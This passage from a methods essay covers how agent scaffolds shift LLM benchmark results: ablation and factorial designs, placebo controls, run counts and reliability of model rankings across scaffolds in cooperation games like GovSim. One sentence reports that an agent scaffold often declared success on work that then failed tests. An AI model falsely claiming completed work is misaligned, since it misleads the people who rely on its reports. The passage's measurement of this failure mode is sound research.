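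In Vats and Golev's own experiment, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Differences in how the scaffolds count tokens may explain part of this gap. Goose's totals average only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that sends its instructions and history to the model each time. Goose reports a single total, whereas the other two scaffolds report prompt, output and cached tokens. Those two differ by only 1.4-fold with Qwen and 1.8-fold with MiniMax. Vats and Golev consider the 40-fold ratio robust because it compares totals, but they also list differences in token accounting among its likely causes.

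Scaffolds with similar pass rates also failed in different ways. When Goose failed, it usually stopped without claiming to have finished. OpenHands-SDK more often declared success on work that then failed the tests, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. These patterns appeared with both models. The scaffolds also had different strengths. On tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, OpenHands-SDK passed 69% of attempts and the other two passed 38%, although this category had only eight tasks.

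Starace's review of earlier work includes a study by Gringras on safety benchmarks, an area closer to cooperation. The study covered six frontier models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations. The scaffold again had little effect, this time on measured safety, once the question format was held constant.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the tasks require different things of the scaffold. An ARC-AGI-3 agent has to remember what it has learned about a game, so a scaffold that discards this knowledge directly hurts its performance. A coding agent leaves much of its progress in files, so if its scaffold drops part of the conversation, the agent can reread them. This uses more tokens but doesn't necessarily make the agent fail the task.

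The studies also differed in how similar their scaffolds were. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, including the same guidance on building software, debugging and testing. This made the comparison fairer but removed differences that users would encounter in practice. Starace's scaffolds differed in their prompts, division of roles and tools.

Tasks that are too easy or too hard can hide a scaffold's effect on other tasks, because they pull the average difference toward zero. With the ReAct loop, Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered every Level 2 GAIA question with attached documents correctly, so a better scaffold could not improve their scores. In the coding study, every combination failed both tasks on configuring system services.

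With only 15 tasks, a few lucky successes can look like a large scaffold effect, and even with 50, a real difference of 10 points can easily go undetected. The coding study's intervals do not exclude a difference of that size. Each headline figure is also the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be an overestimate. The 0.267 on τ-bench is the largest of three models' gaps, and the 28 points on GAIA is the largest gap among ten combinations of model and level, under the more favorable of two ways of handling errors.

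### From task scores to cooperation scores

We can't assume that these effects would have the same size, or even the same direction, on a cooperation benchmark. A scaffold that makes an agent more competent raises its score on a task benchmark, but could lower its score in a social dilemma by helping it see that it can gain by defecting. Keeping more history helped Astra on ARC-AGI-3, but showing agents more history often made them cooperate less in the repeated games that Liu and colleagues studied.

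Cooperation scores can also respond unevenly to changes in behavior. If a different scaffold raises each agent's monthly catch in GovSim from 10 tons to 12, the fish run out in the third month and the survival rate falls from 100% to zero. If it lowers the catch to 6 tons, the survival rate stays at 100%, even though the catch has changed by twice as much. Readers cannot tell which case applies from an average shift of 8 or 28 points on a set of separate tasks.

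Agents in a game also react to one another. A single large catch can provoke retaliation or end an agreement, whereas an agent's answer to one GAIA question has no effect on the next question. A scaffold's small effect on each agent can therefore grow over a run, or a cautious partner can cancel it. So the small gap in the coding study does not show that scaffolds matter little for cooperation.

A direct estimate would require several complete scaffolds, each run with several models in the same social dilemma. No published study seems to have done this. The Concordia Contest ran its scaffolds on only one model, and most cooperation benchmarks use a single scaffold for all the models they test.

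## How to ablate a scaffold in a cooperation benchmark

An ablation can show which part of a scaffold raised or lowered cooperation, whereas swapping whole scaffolds can show only that the choice of scaffold matters. Most of the work comes before the first run, when the researcher lists the components, states the claim, chooses which configurations to compare and which controls to add, sets the number of runs, and decides how to treat failures. Writing these decisions down in advance helps because a cooperation benchmark offers many ways to count a result, such as survival, gain and equality. A researcher who chooses among them after seeing the scores can usually find one that favors the component.

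### Components and claims

The list of components should come from the prompts the model received, since a written description of a scaffold often leaves some components out. For GovSim, the list would include everything from the persona to the code that searches the reply for a number.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a program for auditing agents that can help with ablations. The researcher defines one baseline and a set of conditions that each override part of it. TRACE logs the complete context before every model call and stops the agent from loading instruction files and extensions that happen to be on the researcher's computer, which could otherwise affect every condition unnoticed. It can also run the conditions in random order, so that if the provider changes the model halfway through, the change does not affect only one condition.

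The broader the claim, the more conditions an ablation has to vary. "Persona reminders raise cooperation" could refer to one model in one fishery or to language-model agents in general, and evidence for the first may not support the second. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They gave both players the same strategic, payoff-maximizing persona and changed only its layout. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less when the persona was a bulleted list than when it was a paragraph of prose. The gap between formats was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

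A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that layout doesn't matter. Layout can also confound ablations of reminders. If the original persona is in prose and the reminder is a bulleted list, the comparison mixes the effect of repeating the persona with the effect of reformatting it. Testing several wordings of the same reminder would show whether the result depends on a particular wording.

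Not every detail needs this treatment. When Ye and colleagues changed how the prompt displayed the same history, most cooperation rates moved by less than 10 points. They suggest focusing on the choices most likely to produce the claimed effect by accident, and preregistering both the variations and the criterion for deciding whether the claim holds across them. For the reminders, the criterion might be a rise of at least 10 points with every wording.

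### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

The usual ablation starts from the complete scaffold and removes one component at a time. Suppose a researcher tests two stabilizers, persona reminders and summaries, and obtains these invented cooperation scores:

| | No summaries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reminders | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Reminders | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Removing the reminders from the complete scaffold lowers cooperation from 0.60 to 0.55, so they appear to contribute 0.05. Adding them to the bare agent raises cooperation from 0.40 to 0.70, an apparent contribution of 0.30. Both figures are correct, but they apply to different agents. The main effect of the reminders is the average of the two, 0.175, which is a poor estimate for either agent.

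The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. If the components' effects added up, the complete scaffold would score 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85, which is 0.25 higher than its actual score. Summaries add 0.15 to the bare agent's score but subtract 0.10 when the reminders are present, so their main effect is only 0.025. A report that gave only this average would make summaries seem to have almost no effect.

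Interactions of this kind can arise because two components do the same job. For example, a reminder of the group's goal adds less when the summary already opens with that goal. The problem can be worse in GovSim, because survival time is capped at twelve months. If either component alone were enough to keep the fish alive all year, removing one at a time would not change survival time, and the researcher might conclude that neither matters unless they also removed both and saw the collapse.

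Memory and personality interacted in the cooperation simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, where long memory did far more damage when agents had personalities than when they did not. Testing memory under only one of these conditions would have missed the interaction.

A factorial design avoids the problem by running every combination of components. For two components that means four configurations, and every run helps to estimate both main effects.

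### Thirty-two combinations of five components

The most complete factorial test of a scaffold so far measures task performance, not cooperation. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests all 32 combinations of five common components, each a block of text in the prompt: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to check progress after each step). The main tests use Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several articles, and 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

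Adding components often made the agent worse, which Liu calls cross-component interference. HotpotQA answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how well their words match the correct answer. Tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten random seeds, compared with 0.177 for all five components (p = 0.023). All ten larger combinations in the published comparison averaged less than tool use alone, and six of these differences were significant before correction for multiple tests. On GSM8K, the best combination (tool use, structured reasoning and reflection) solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for all five components.

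The harm seems to shrink as models improve. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the smaller model's HotpotQA score but raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama from 0.369 to 0.441. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with tool use alone and 0.398 with all five components. These results come from single seeds, but they suggest that an ablation on one model may not hold for another.

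It is less clear how much the components interact. Liu reports that a formula that adds up five separate effects explains 91.6% of the variance in the HotpotQA scores and predicts unseen combinations better than one that includes interactions between pairs of components. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variance in the published scores, so almost any formula that includes it will fit well. The other four components could still interact substantially.

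Liu also describes components that help in some combinations and hurt in others. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to planning, tool use and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. These figures come from the first sweep, which used one seed. Over ten seeds, the combination that had scored 0.254 averaged 0.170, so much of the apparent gain was probably luck. When a factorial design has few runs per combination, some of the many interactions it shows will be noise.

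Tool use also dominated because its block of text included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it had trouble answering at all. The same thing could easily happen in a fishing game. If the persona prompt also tells the agent to write its catch after the word "Answer", removing the persona will produce replies the scaffold can't read, and the score will depend on whatever harvest the scaffold substitutes. Before removing a component, the researcher should move anything the game needs into a part of the prompt that stays.

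### Running only some of the combinations

Each added component doubles the number of combinations. A fractional design runs only a balanced subset of them. With five components, this could be the 16 of the 32 combinations that have an odd number of components switched on. Each component is on in eight of these and off in the other eight, and for any two components, each of the four possible on/off settings occurs four times.

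To show what this would have saved and lost, the table gives each component's main effect on Liu's published HotpotQA scores, calculated first from all 32 combinations and then from those 16.

| Component | All 32 combinations | 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.162 | +0.158 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| Reflection | +0.006 | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.019 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.033 | −0.051 |

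Half the runs would have led to much the same conclusions about single components, but some effects would have been impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In this 16-run design, each main effect is mixed with the interaction of the other four components, which is usually small. Each interaction between two components is mixed with the interaction of the other three, which can be a problem. For example, the largest interaction that Liu reports, among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, would look like an interaction between planning and memory.

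Testing a smaller fraction of the possible combinations confounds more effects with one another. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four additions to a coding agent using eight of the 16 combinations. This design separates main effects from pairwise interactions, but confounds the pairwise interactions with one another. On the validation tasks, semantic search lowered the score by 0.037 and the other three additions changed it by about 0.01 or less, which is enough to decide which component to examine more closely.

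Researchers can also work in stages. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026), a study of training small models, used a half-size design to screen five factors for main effects and left interactions to a follow-up with fewer factors. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a similar medical experiment, ENACT, which tested 32 of the 64 combinations of six changes to clinical feedback in order to drop the weak changes before a real-world trial.

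For a cooperation benchmark with only three stabilizers, it is better to run all eight combinations than the half-size design of four, which mixes each component's main effect with the interaction between the other two. If reminders and summaries interact as strongly as in the invented example, the half-size design would count their interaction as part of the third component's effect.

### Controls that change only the content

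Besides repeating the persona, a persona reminder lengthens the prompt, shifts the position of everything after it and, if the scaffold sends it separately, adds a model call. Any of these could change the agent's next catch. A placebo condition helps separate the effect of the reminder's content from these other effects by inserting irrelevant text of equal length at the same moments, for instance about the color of John's boat. If the placebo raises cooperation as much as the reminder does, the reminder's content was not responsible for the increase.

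Length can matter even when the added text is useless. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) measured how often one agent persuaded another, and tested replacing the written reasoning with other text of exactly the same length. The original reasoning persuaded in 65.8% of cases, meaningless padding in 62.3%, and a single repeated conclusion in 70.9%. In a game where agents negotiate catch limits, a component that makes messages longer could therefore change the outcome without improving the arguments.

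Plain truncation is a useful control for summaries. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) compared summaries in a long-term memory test with the last part of the original text, cut to the same number of tokens. The difference in usefulness was 0.05 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.17), so there was no clear evidence that the model's choice of content helped. Keeping the last part worked better than keeping the first part by 0.10 (interval 0.01 to 0.21), which shows that content can matter when length is fixed. A summary in a fishing game also requires an extra model call each month. To match this in the control condition, researchers can ask the model to summarize something unrelated and then insert the truncated record.

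Padding should replace only the component being tested. *RoutePrism* (2026), a study of how the order of construction affects an agent's memory, put neutral padding only inside the memory field and left the question and the evidence unchanged. The difference between the memories remained when the prompts were equal in length. Liu's padding control is less informative. Real components scored 0.198 and 0.177, while padding of the same length scored 0.031 and 0.024. The padding scores are close to what agents scored without tool use, so the padding had probably replaced the instructions for submitting an answer. A better control would have kept tool use and padded only the rest.

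Replacing content can reveal more than removing it. *The Memory Curse* replaced histories of past moves with invented ones, and Alisch and colleagues swapped two agents' memories. A researcher can also corrupt the content. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) first removed elements of a scaffold, then made its information inconsistent, and finally changed the model. If a fishing agent reads a summary with the wrong catches and behaves exactly as before, it probably wasn't using the summary.

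### Varying a setting instead of switching it off

Many scaffold components can be varied by degree as well as turned on or off. A scaffold can repeat the persona every month, every third month or once a year, and it can show two past rounds or eighty. A dose-response test runs a component at several of these levels. A steady rise in cooperation as reminders become more frequent is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference between "on" and "off", and gives designers a setting they can use.

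The shape of the curve relating a scaffold setting to cooperation may be the main finding. *The Memory Curse* (Liu et al.) found that, in experiments with explicit reasoning, average cooperation was higher with two visible rounds than with none or eighty. A researcher who compared only none with eighty would report that memory raises cooperation by 27 points, while one who compared only two with eighty would report a drop of the same size. Detecting a peak requires at least three levels, which should include the settings that other benchmarks use.

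### Runs that fail

Removing a stabilizer will make some runs incoherent, and how the researcher counts them can determine the result. Suppose half the runs stay coherent and score 0.70 on cooperation, while the other half become incoherent and score 0.20. The mean is 0.45 over all runs, but 0.70 if the researcher discards the incoherent ones.

Now suppose that with the stabilizer every run stays coherent and scores 0.70. The stabilizer then raises cooperation by 0.25 over all runs but has no effect over coherent runs. Someone deciding whether to use the system needs the result over all runs, because the breakdowns will happen in practice too. The result over coherent runs is of more interest to someone studying the model's inclination to cooperate.

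The coherent-only figure can also be biased, because the runs that stay coherent without the stabilizer may be the easy ones. Suppose the runs that become coherent only with the stabilizer come from harder situations and cooperate at only 0.50. Among coherent runs, the stabilizer then seems to lower average cooperation from 0.70 to 0.60, although it made no run less cooperative. Over all runs, it raises cooperation from 0.45 to 0.60. A report should therefore give the mean over coherent runs, the mean over all runs, and the failure rate for each condition, so that readers can see how much the selection might matter.

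Other benchmarks use different rules for failures, and neither of the common ones carries over directly to cooperation benchmarks. Ho and colleagues gave every empty or unreadable output a score of zero. On ten harder tasks, their best version raised the average from 0.720 to 0.789. The whole improvement came from two tasks on which the plain agent had sometimes failed badly, where scores rose by 0.406 and 0.284. Zero is a sensible score for an input file that doesn't work, but in a social dilemma it makes a crash look like greed, as with *M3-BENCH*.

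Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, took the opposite approach with an agent that plays the card game Slay the Spire 2. They counted only completed games and repeated any game in which the scaffold failed. Repeating a game is reasonable after a lost connection, which has nothing to do with the agent's choices. It would be a mistake if the agent keeps writing replies the program cannot parse, because the repeated runs would hide the problem the stabilizer is supposed to fix.

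The rule should therefore distinguish causes, and someone who hasn't seen the cooperation scores should apply it. It also has to hold when it is inconvenient. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) required a benchmark to have at least 1,000 test questions to count toward its main hypothesis. One benchmark had 977, so the study ran it as a declared exploratory test instead.

### How many runs

Cheng and colleagues built their agent so that they could switch off separate layers of its memory. It won 3 of 10 games without the scaffold's memory and skills, and 6 of 10 with a library of strategic advice that the scaffold inserted in matching situations. The 95% intervals for these win rates are 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly a third of such experiments. The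 researchers call the result directional.

If the true win rates were 30% and 60%, ten games per condition would give only about a 12% chance of a significant result with Fisher's test. An 80% chance would take about 42 games per condition by the standard formula for comparing two proportions, and a few more with Fisher's test. The conditions with 3 and 6 wins also differed in parts of the prompt other than the advice. The full prompt alone, with 4 wins, is a more closely matched baseline for the 6 wins with the advice added, but the gap is smaller, so that comparison would need about 97 games per condition.

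The same formula applies to a survival rate in GovSim, since each run either lasts twelve months or does not. Graded scores, such as the share of cooperative moves, usually need fewer runs. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number per condition is roughly

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect. Suppose σ is 0.20 in the example with reminders and summaries. Detecting the effect of 0.30 on the bare agent takes about 7 runs per condition, while detecting the effect of 0.05 on the agent with summaries takes about 250. An interaction compares four means instead of two, which doubles the requirement for a difference of a given size, so the interaction of −0.25 needs about 20 runs in each of the four cells.

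These counts refer to complete runs. Five agents fishing for twelve months make 60 harvests, but because the agents respond to one another, the whole run is one independent observation. Ye and colleagues counted this way and used 30 runs per condition. GovSim used five, which is enough to detect a total collapse but little else. Similarly, when *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared memory settings in psychological tasks, the overall effect of memory had the same sign in all five seeds, but five seeds were too few to rank individual configurations.

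Researchers can use a small pilot to estimate σ. They should not use it to choose which component to test unless they then collect new runs, because the component that looks best in a pilot has usually been lucky. In Liu's experiment, for example, tool use scored 0.284 in the first sweep but averaged 0.233 over ten seeds.

### Is it too expensive?

Ablations take a lot of compute and time when simulations are long. In GovSim, four configurations with 20 full runs each would use about 54 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens for a single model. A median game in Cheng and colleagues' experiment lasted about 80 minutes, so a condition with 42 games takes about 56 hours of play.

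Some claims can be tested in shorter games. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared agents with and without communication across many other conditions in 4,320 prisoner's dilemmas, which was feasible because each game lasted one or ten rounds. Short games cannot show drift that takes months to develop. To test for such drift, researchers could save a run halfway through and continue it several times with and without the component. Continuations of the same run share a history, so the design still needs many separate starting points, but each first half only has to be run once.

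A researcher without the resources for any of these tests can still publish a benchmark. Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need more testing, and that authors should list what they left untested. Without an ablation, though, a researcher cannot attribute the cooperation to the reminders or to the model's own disposition.

### Would anyone deploy the ablated agent?

Critics can also object that an ablated agent's behavior is irrelevant because deployed agents run with memory and retries. This objection has some force when the ablation removes so much that the agent can no longer play.

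In most cases, the objection is a reason to choose better comparisons. A company that already uses summaries wants to know what reminders would add to its own agent. In the invented example they would add 0.05, so the bare agent's gain of 0.30 would be misleading. The company could also compare summaries with a truncated record, since both are realistic ways to fit a long history into a prompt. The bare agent is still needed as a baseline, even if no one plans to deploy it. If the deployed agent cooperates at a rate of 0.60, only the versions without reminders and summaries can show how much of that came from the scaffold.

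## Scaffold choice as a source of variance in model rankings

Most cooperation benchmarks run every model in one scaffold and publish a ranking. Ablations can explain the scores behind that ranking, but they don't show whether another competent team, with its own prompts and memory routine, would have ranked the models in the same order. To find out, researchers need results from several models in several scaffolds and a way to attribute the differences in scores to their causes.

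Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements of behavior, is such a method. Suppose several examiners each mark every student's essay in an exam. The students are the *object of measurement*, which the scores are meant to distinguish. The examiners are a *facet*, a condition that could vary without changing what the exam is meant to measure. A strict examiner lowers every mark without changing the students' order, but one who dislikes long sentences lowers some marks more than others, so the order depends on who did the marking. In a cooperation benchmark, models take the place of students and scaffolds take the place of examiners.

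### Main effects and interactions

These invented cooperation scores come from three models in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Main effects and interactions work much as in an ablation, but the starting point is the average of all six scores, 0.65. Model A averages 0.70, so its main effect is +0.05, and scaffold Y averages 0.80, so its main effect is +0.15. Adding both effects to 0.65 gives a predicted score of 0.85 for Model A in scaffold Y. The actual score is 0.80, so the interaction is −0.05. For Model C in scaffold Y, the interaction is +0.10.

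Moving from scaffold X to scaffold Y raises the scores of models A and B by 0.20 each, so A stays 0.10 ahead of B. A scaffold effect that is equal for all models leaves the differences between their scores unchanged. Model C gains 0.50 and goes from last place to first. If every model runs in the same scaffolds, only the interaction between model and scaffold can reorder the models.

### The claim decides what counts as error

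A company that plans to use model C in scaffold Y will get the 0.90, so for that company the interaction behind C's jump is part of the signal. A researcher who calls C the most cooperative of the three models is making a broader claim, which should hold in scaffolds that nobody has tried yet. That claim is about C's *universe score*, its average over all the scaffolds and runs that the claim covers, so an advantage specific to Y counts as error.

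For a regulator who requires a score of at least 0.60, the scaffold's main effect counts as error too. Only Model A passes in scaffold X, while all three models pass in scaffold Y. The shift in scores between scaffolds leaves A and B in the same order, but it determines whether B passes.

### A reliability formula for cooperation runs

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the objects of measurement. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for benchmarks in which models attempt many tasks in several scaffolds. The version below is an adaptation to cooperation runs. It treats the benchmark as a single game, replaces the tasks with repeated runs, and uses the cooperation score itself where the original uses the log-odds of solving a task:

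Reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s + V_E/(s r))

V_M is the variance of the models' universe scores, V_MS is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction, and V_E is the variance between runs of the same configuration. Each model plays r runs in each of s scaffolds. The scaffold's main effect cancels, so it does not appear. Adding scaffolds shrinks both error terms, while adding runs to the same scaffolds shrinks only the V_E term.

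Suppose that V_M is 0.020, V_MS is 0.015 and V_E is 0.030. These values are invented.

| Scaffolds | Runs per scaffold | Interaction error | Run-to-run error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.0150 | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.0150 | 0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0075 | 0.003 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.0030 | 0.003 | 0.77 |

With one scaffold, ten runs per model give a reliability of 0.53, and adding more runs cannot raise it above 0.57. Spreading the same ten runs over five scaffolds raises it to 0.77. Reliability equals the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a ranking puts about 76% of model pairs in the right order at a reliability of 0.53 and about 84% at 0.77.

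The ten runs in one scaffold are much more reliable for ranking the models within that scaffold only. The interaction then counts as signal, and the reliability is (0.020 + 0.015) / (0.020 + 0.015 + 0.003) = 0.92, compared with 0.53 when the same data are used to rank the models across scaffolds.

Ten scaffolds with one run each would in theory reach 0.82. But building or adapting a scaffold usually takes far more work than doing another run, and with only one run per scaffold, the researcher could not separate the interaction from chance.

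### Estimates from agent leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues estimated such variances from 30,859 attempts at tasks in 22 benchmarks. Their main figures come from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton University platform that covers web browsing, coding, scientific work and customer service. They used the other 13 only to check a result about pooling. The nine include 54 models and 13 scaffolds, counting a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. None of the 22 benchmarks is a social dilemma, so the estimates show how large the problem can be for agents in general, not how large it is for cooperation.

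| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | For models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
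| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank model–scaffold systems reliably, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. In the same data, the values for the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841. In a ranking of systems, everything the scaffold contributes counts as signal and only task-related noise has to be averaged out, whereas a ranking of models has to hold across scaffolds.

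Extra tasks would help little, as the last column shows. The largest gain is 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, would gain 0.005. Adding tasks in the same two scaffolds only measures each model's advantage in those scaffolds more precisely. A cooperation benchmark would have the same limit if its designers added hundreds of runs or slightly different lakes but kept one scaffold.

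Hardy and colleagues also define *inter-scaffold reliability*, the degree to which two scaffolds rank the same models alike on the same tasks. In the adapted notation it is V_M / (V_M + V_MS + V_E/r), which again gives 0.53 for the invented values with ten runs per scaffold. Their estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The two benchmarks seem to differ, but the intervals are wide, and the Online Mind2Web data are consistent with anything from almost no agreement between scaffolds to a moderate amount.

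The width comes from sparse data, since each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds and many models ran in just one of them. USACO, a set of programming problems, has 13 models but only 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. For these benchmarks, the estimated interaction must depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions. Together, the nine benchmarks support any single figure much less strongly than they support the conclusion that model rankings are less reliable than system rankings.

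A scaffold can also change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific differences are larger between scaffolds than between models. In a cooperation benchmark, one scaffold could help agents preserve the fishery and another could help them preserve the pasture, while their average scores are the same.

If a claim covers many kinds of task, adding different kinds helps more than adding more tasks of the same kind. With the total number of tasks held fixed, spreading them across all nine benchmarks raises the projected reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. For cooperation, the equivalent would be to test several different games. GovSim suggests that the choice of game matters a great deal, since GPT-4-turbo survived every fishery run and no pasture run. Several scaffolds are still needed,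 because a model that has an advantage in one scaffold can keep it across every game that uses that scaffold.

Reliability was lower for claims about the score itself, such as whether a model passes a threshold. This was true on all nine benchmarks, and on several reliability was close to zero. Hardy and colleagues conclude that these data cannot support reliable absolute scores.

### Grids of models and scaffolds

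Leaderboards are missing some combinations of model and scaffold because teams choose which ones to submit. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested every combination of five open-weight models and five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks with three random seeds. It split the variation in average scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the differences between seeds. Its *harness share* is the scaffold's main effect plus the interaction, divided by the total variation.

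Across four kinds of task, the model accounted on average for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and chance differences between repeated runs for 18%. The scaffold and the interaction together therefore accounted for about a quarter. Their share rose to 40% on questions about long patient histories, where a scaffold has to find old evidence and put it in the prompt. On complex data workflows, which the agents rarely completed, chance differences between runs accounted for 40% of the variation, slightly more than the model's 36%.

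Much of the scaffolds' effect came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the two kinds of task where Wang and colleagues could check this, answer rates differed between scaffolds by up to 0.54. On questions that the agents answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06. Cooperation benchmarks often substitute a default action for a missing answer, so a difference in answer rates between scaffolds could show up as a difference in cooperation.

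*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* seems to contradict these results. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks, twice each, and found that changing the scaffold produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
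| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, which limits the differences between models, and built scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate. The models in *MedicalHarness* were more varied. Neither study shows in general whether scaffolds matter more than models, because that depends on how much the models differ from one another and how much the scaffolds do.

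The ratio of 7.8 is also a poor guide to rankings. All three models improved with each better scaffold, and based on the published averages, this shared improvement accounts for 88% of the variation, the interaction between scaffold and model for 9%, and the models for 3%. Wang and colleagues prove that in balanced grids the interaction adds equally to both variances in the ratio, so whether the scaffold or the model has the larger variance depends only on their main effects. A scaffold that raised every model's score by 20 points would produce a huge ratio without changing the ranking.

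Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend counting reversals as well. They compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order changed in six of nine comparisons. This is the maximum for three models and three scaffolds, but 4.5 changes would be expected if a coin toss decided the order of each pair of models in each scaffold.

The smallest design that can show a reversal is a grid of two models and two scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to keep the tasks, their order, the environment, the scoring and the stopping rules the same in all four cells. The two scaffolds should differ in something that could plausibly matter, such as how they compress the history or recover from errors. For a fishing game, researchers could run both models with GovSim's selected memories and with a complete log of catches and promises, repeating each of the four configurations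 many times.

A grid of two models and two scaffolds can show that a ranking does not hold in every scaffold, but it cannot measure how much rankings vary in general. Even with unlimited runs, it provides only one independent comparison for estimating V_MS, the variance of the model-by-scaffold interaction. If interaction effects are roughly normal, the 95% interval for V_MS runs from about a fifth of the estimate to a thousand times the estimate. With five models and five scaffolds, it narrows to between about half and 2.3 times the estimate.

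### Randomness between identical runs

The formula's last term, V_E, covers differences between runs with identical settings. The leaderboards contain few repeated attempts, so Hardy and colleagues could not estimate it separately. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured it directly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all.

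The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. A published improvement of two or three points could therefore come from a lucky run. Even at a temperature of zero, Qwen3-32B in one scaffold scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change the model's next token. Two attempts at the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

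Noise of this kind could easily explain the reversals in the three-by-three grid. Suppose scores on 500 tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs, a typical value in the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues. With 100 tasks and two runs per cell, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 3.4 points. Eight of the nine gaps between models in the grid are smaller than that, at 3 points or less.

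Cooperation runs are probably noisier than coding runs. A coding score averages 500 separate problems, so random variation partly cancels out, whereas in a single GovSim run, one early overcatch can change every later month. If a model's agents survive half the time, a survival rate estimated from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points. GovSim sets the temperature to zero, but this does not guarantee identical runs.

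Both scaffolds in the coding experiment kept the complete conversation, so the measurements don't capture any effect of summarization on variation between runs. Summaries could increase this variation, since the model may describe the same month differently each time, or reduce it by dropping incidental details that would have made two runs diverge.

### What changes when agents share a game

As in an ablation, each complete run counts as one observation. Treating five agents in ten runs as 50 observations makes V_E look too small and the ranking look too reliable. If the scores of agents in the same run have a correlation of 0.8, the 50 scores carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. The correlation can also be negative. When five agents compete for the last fish, a large catch for one leaves less for the others, and the group's total varies less than the individual shares.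 Using one score per run avoids having to know the correlation.

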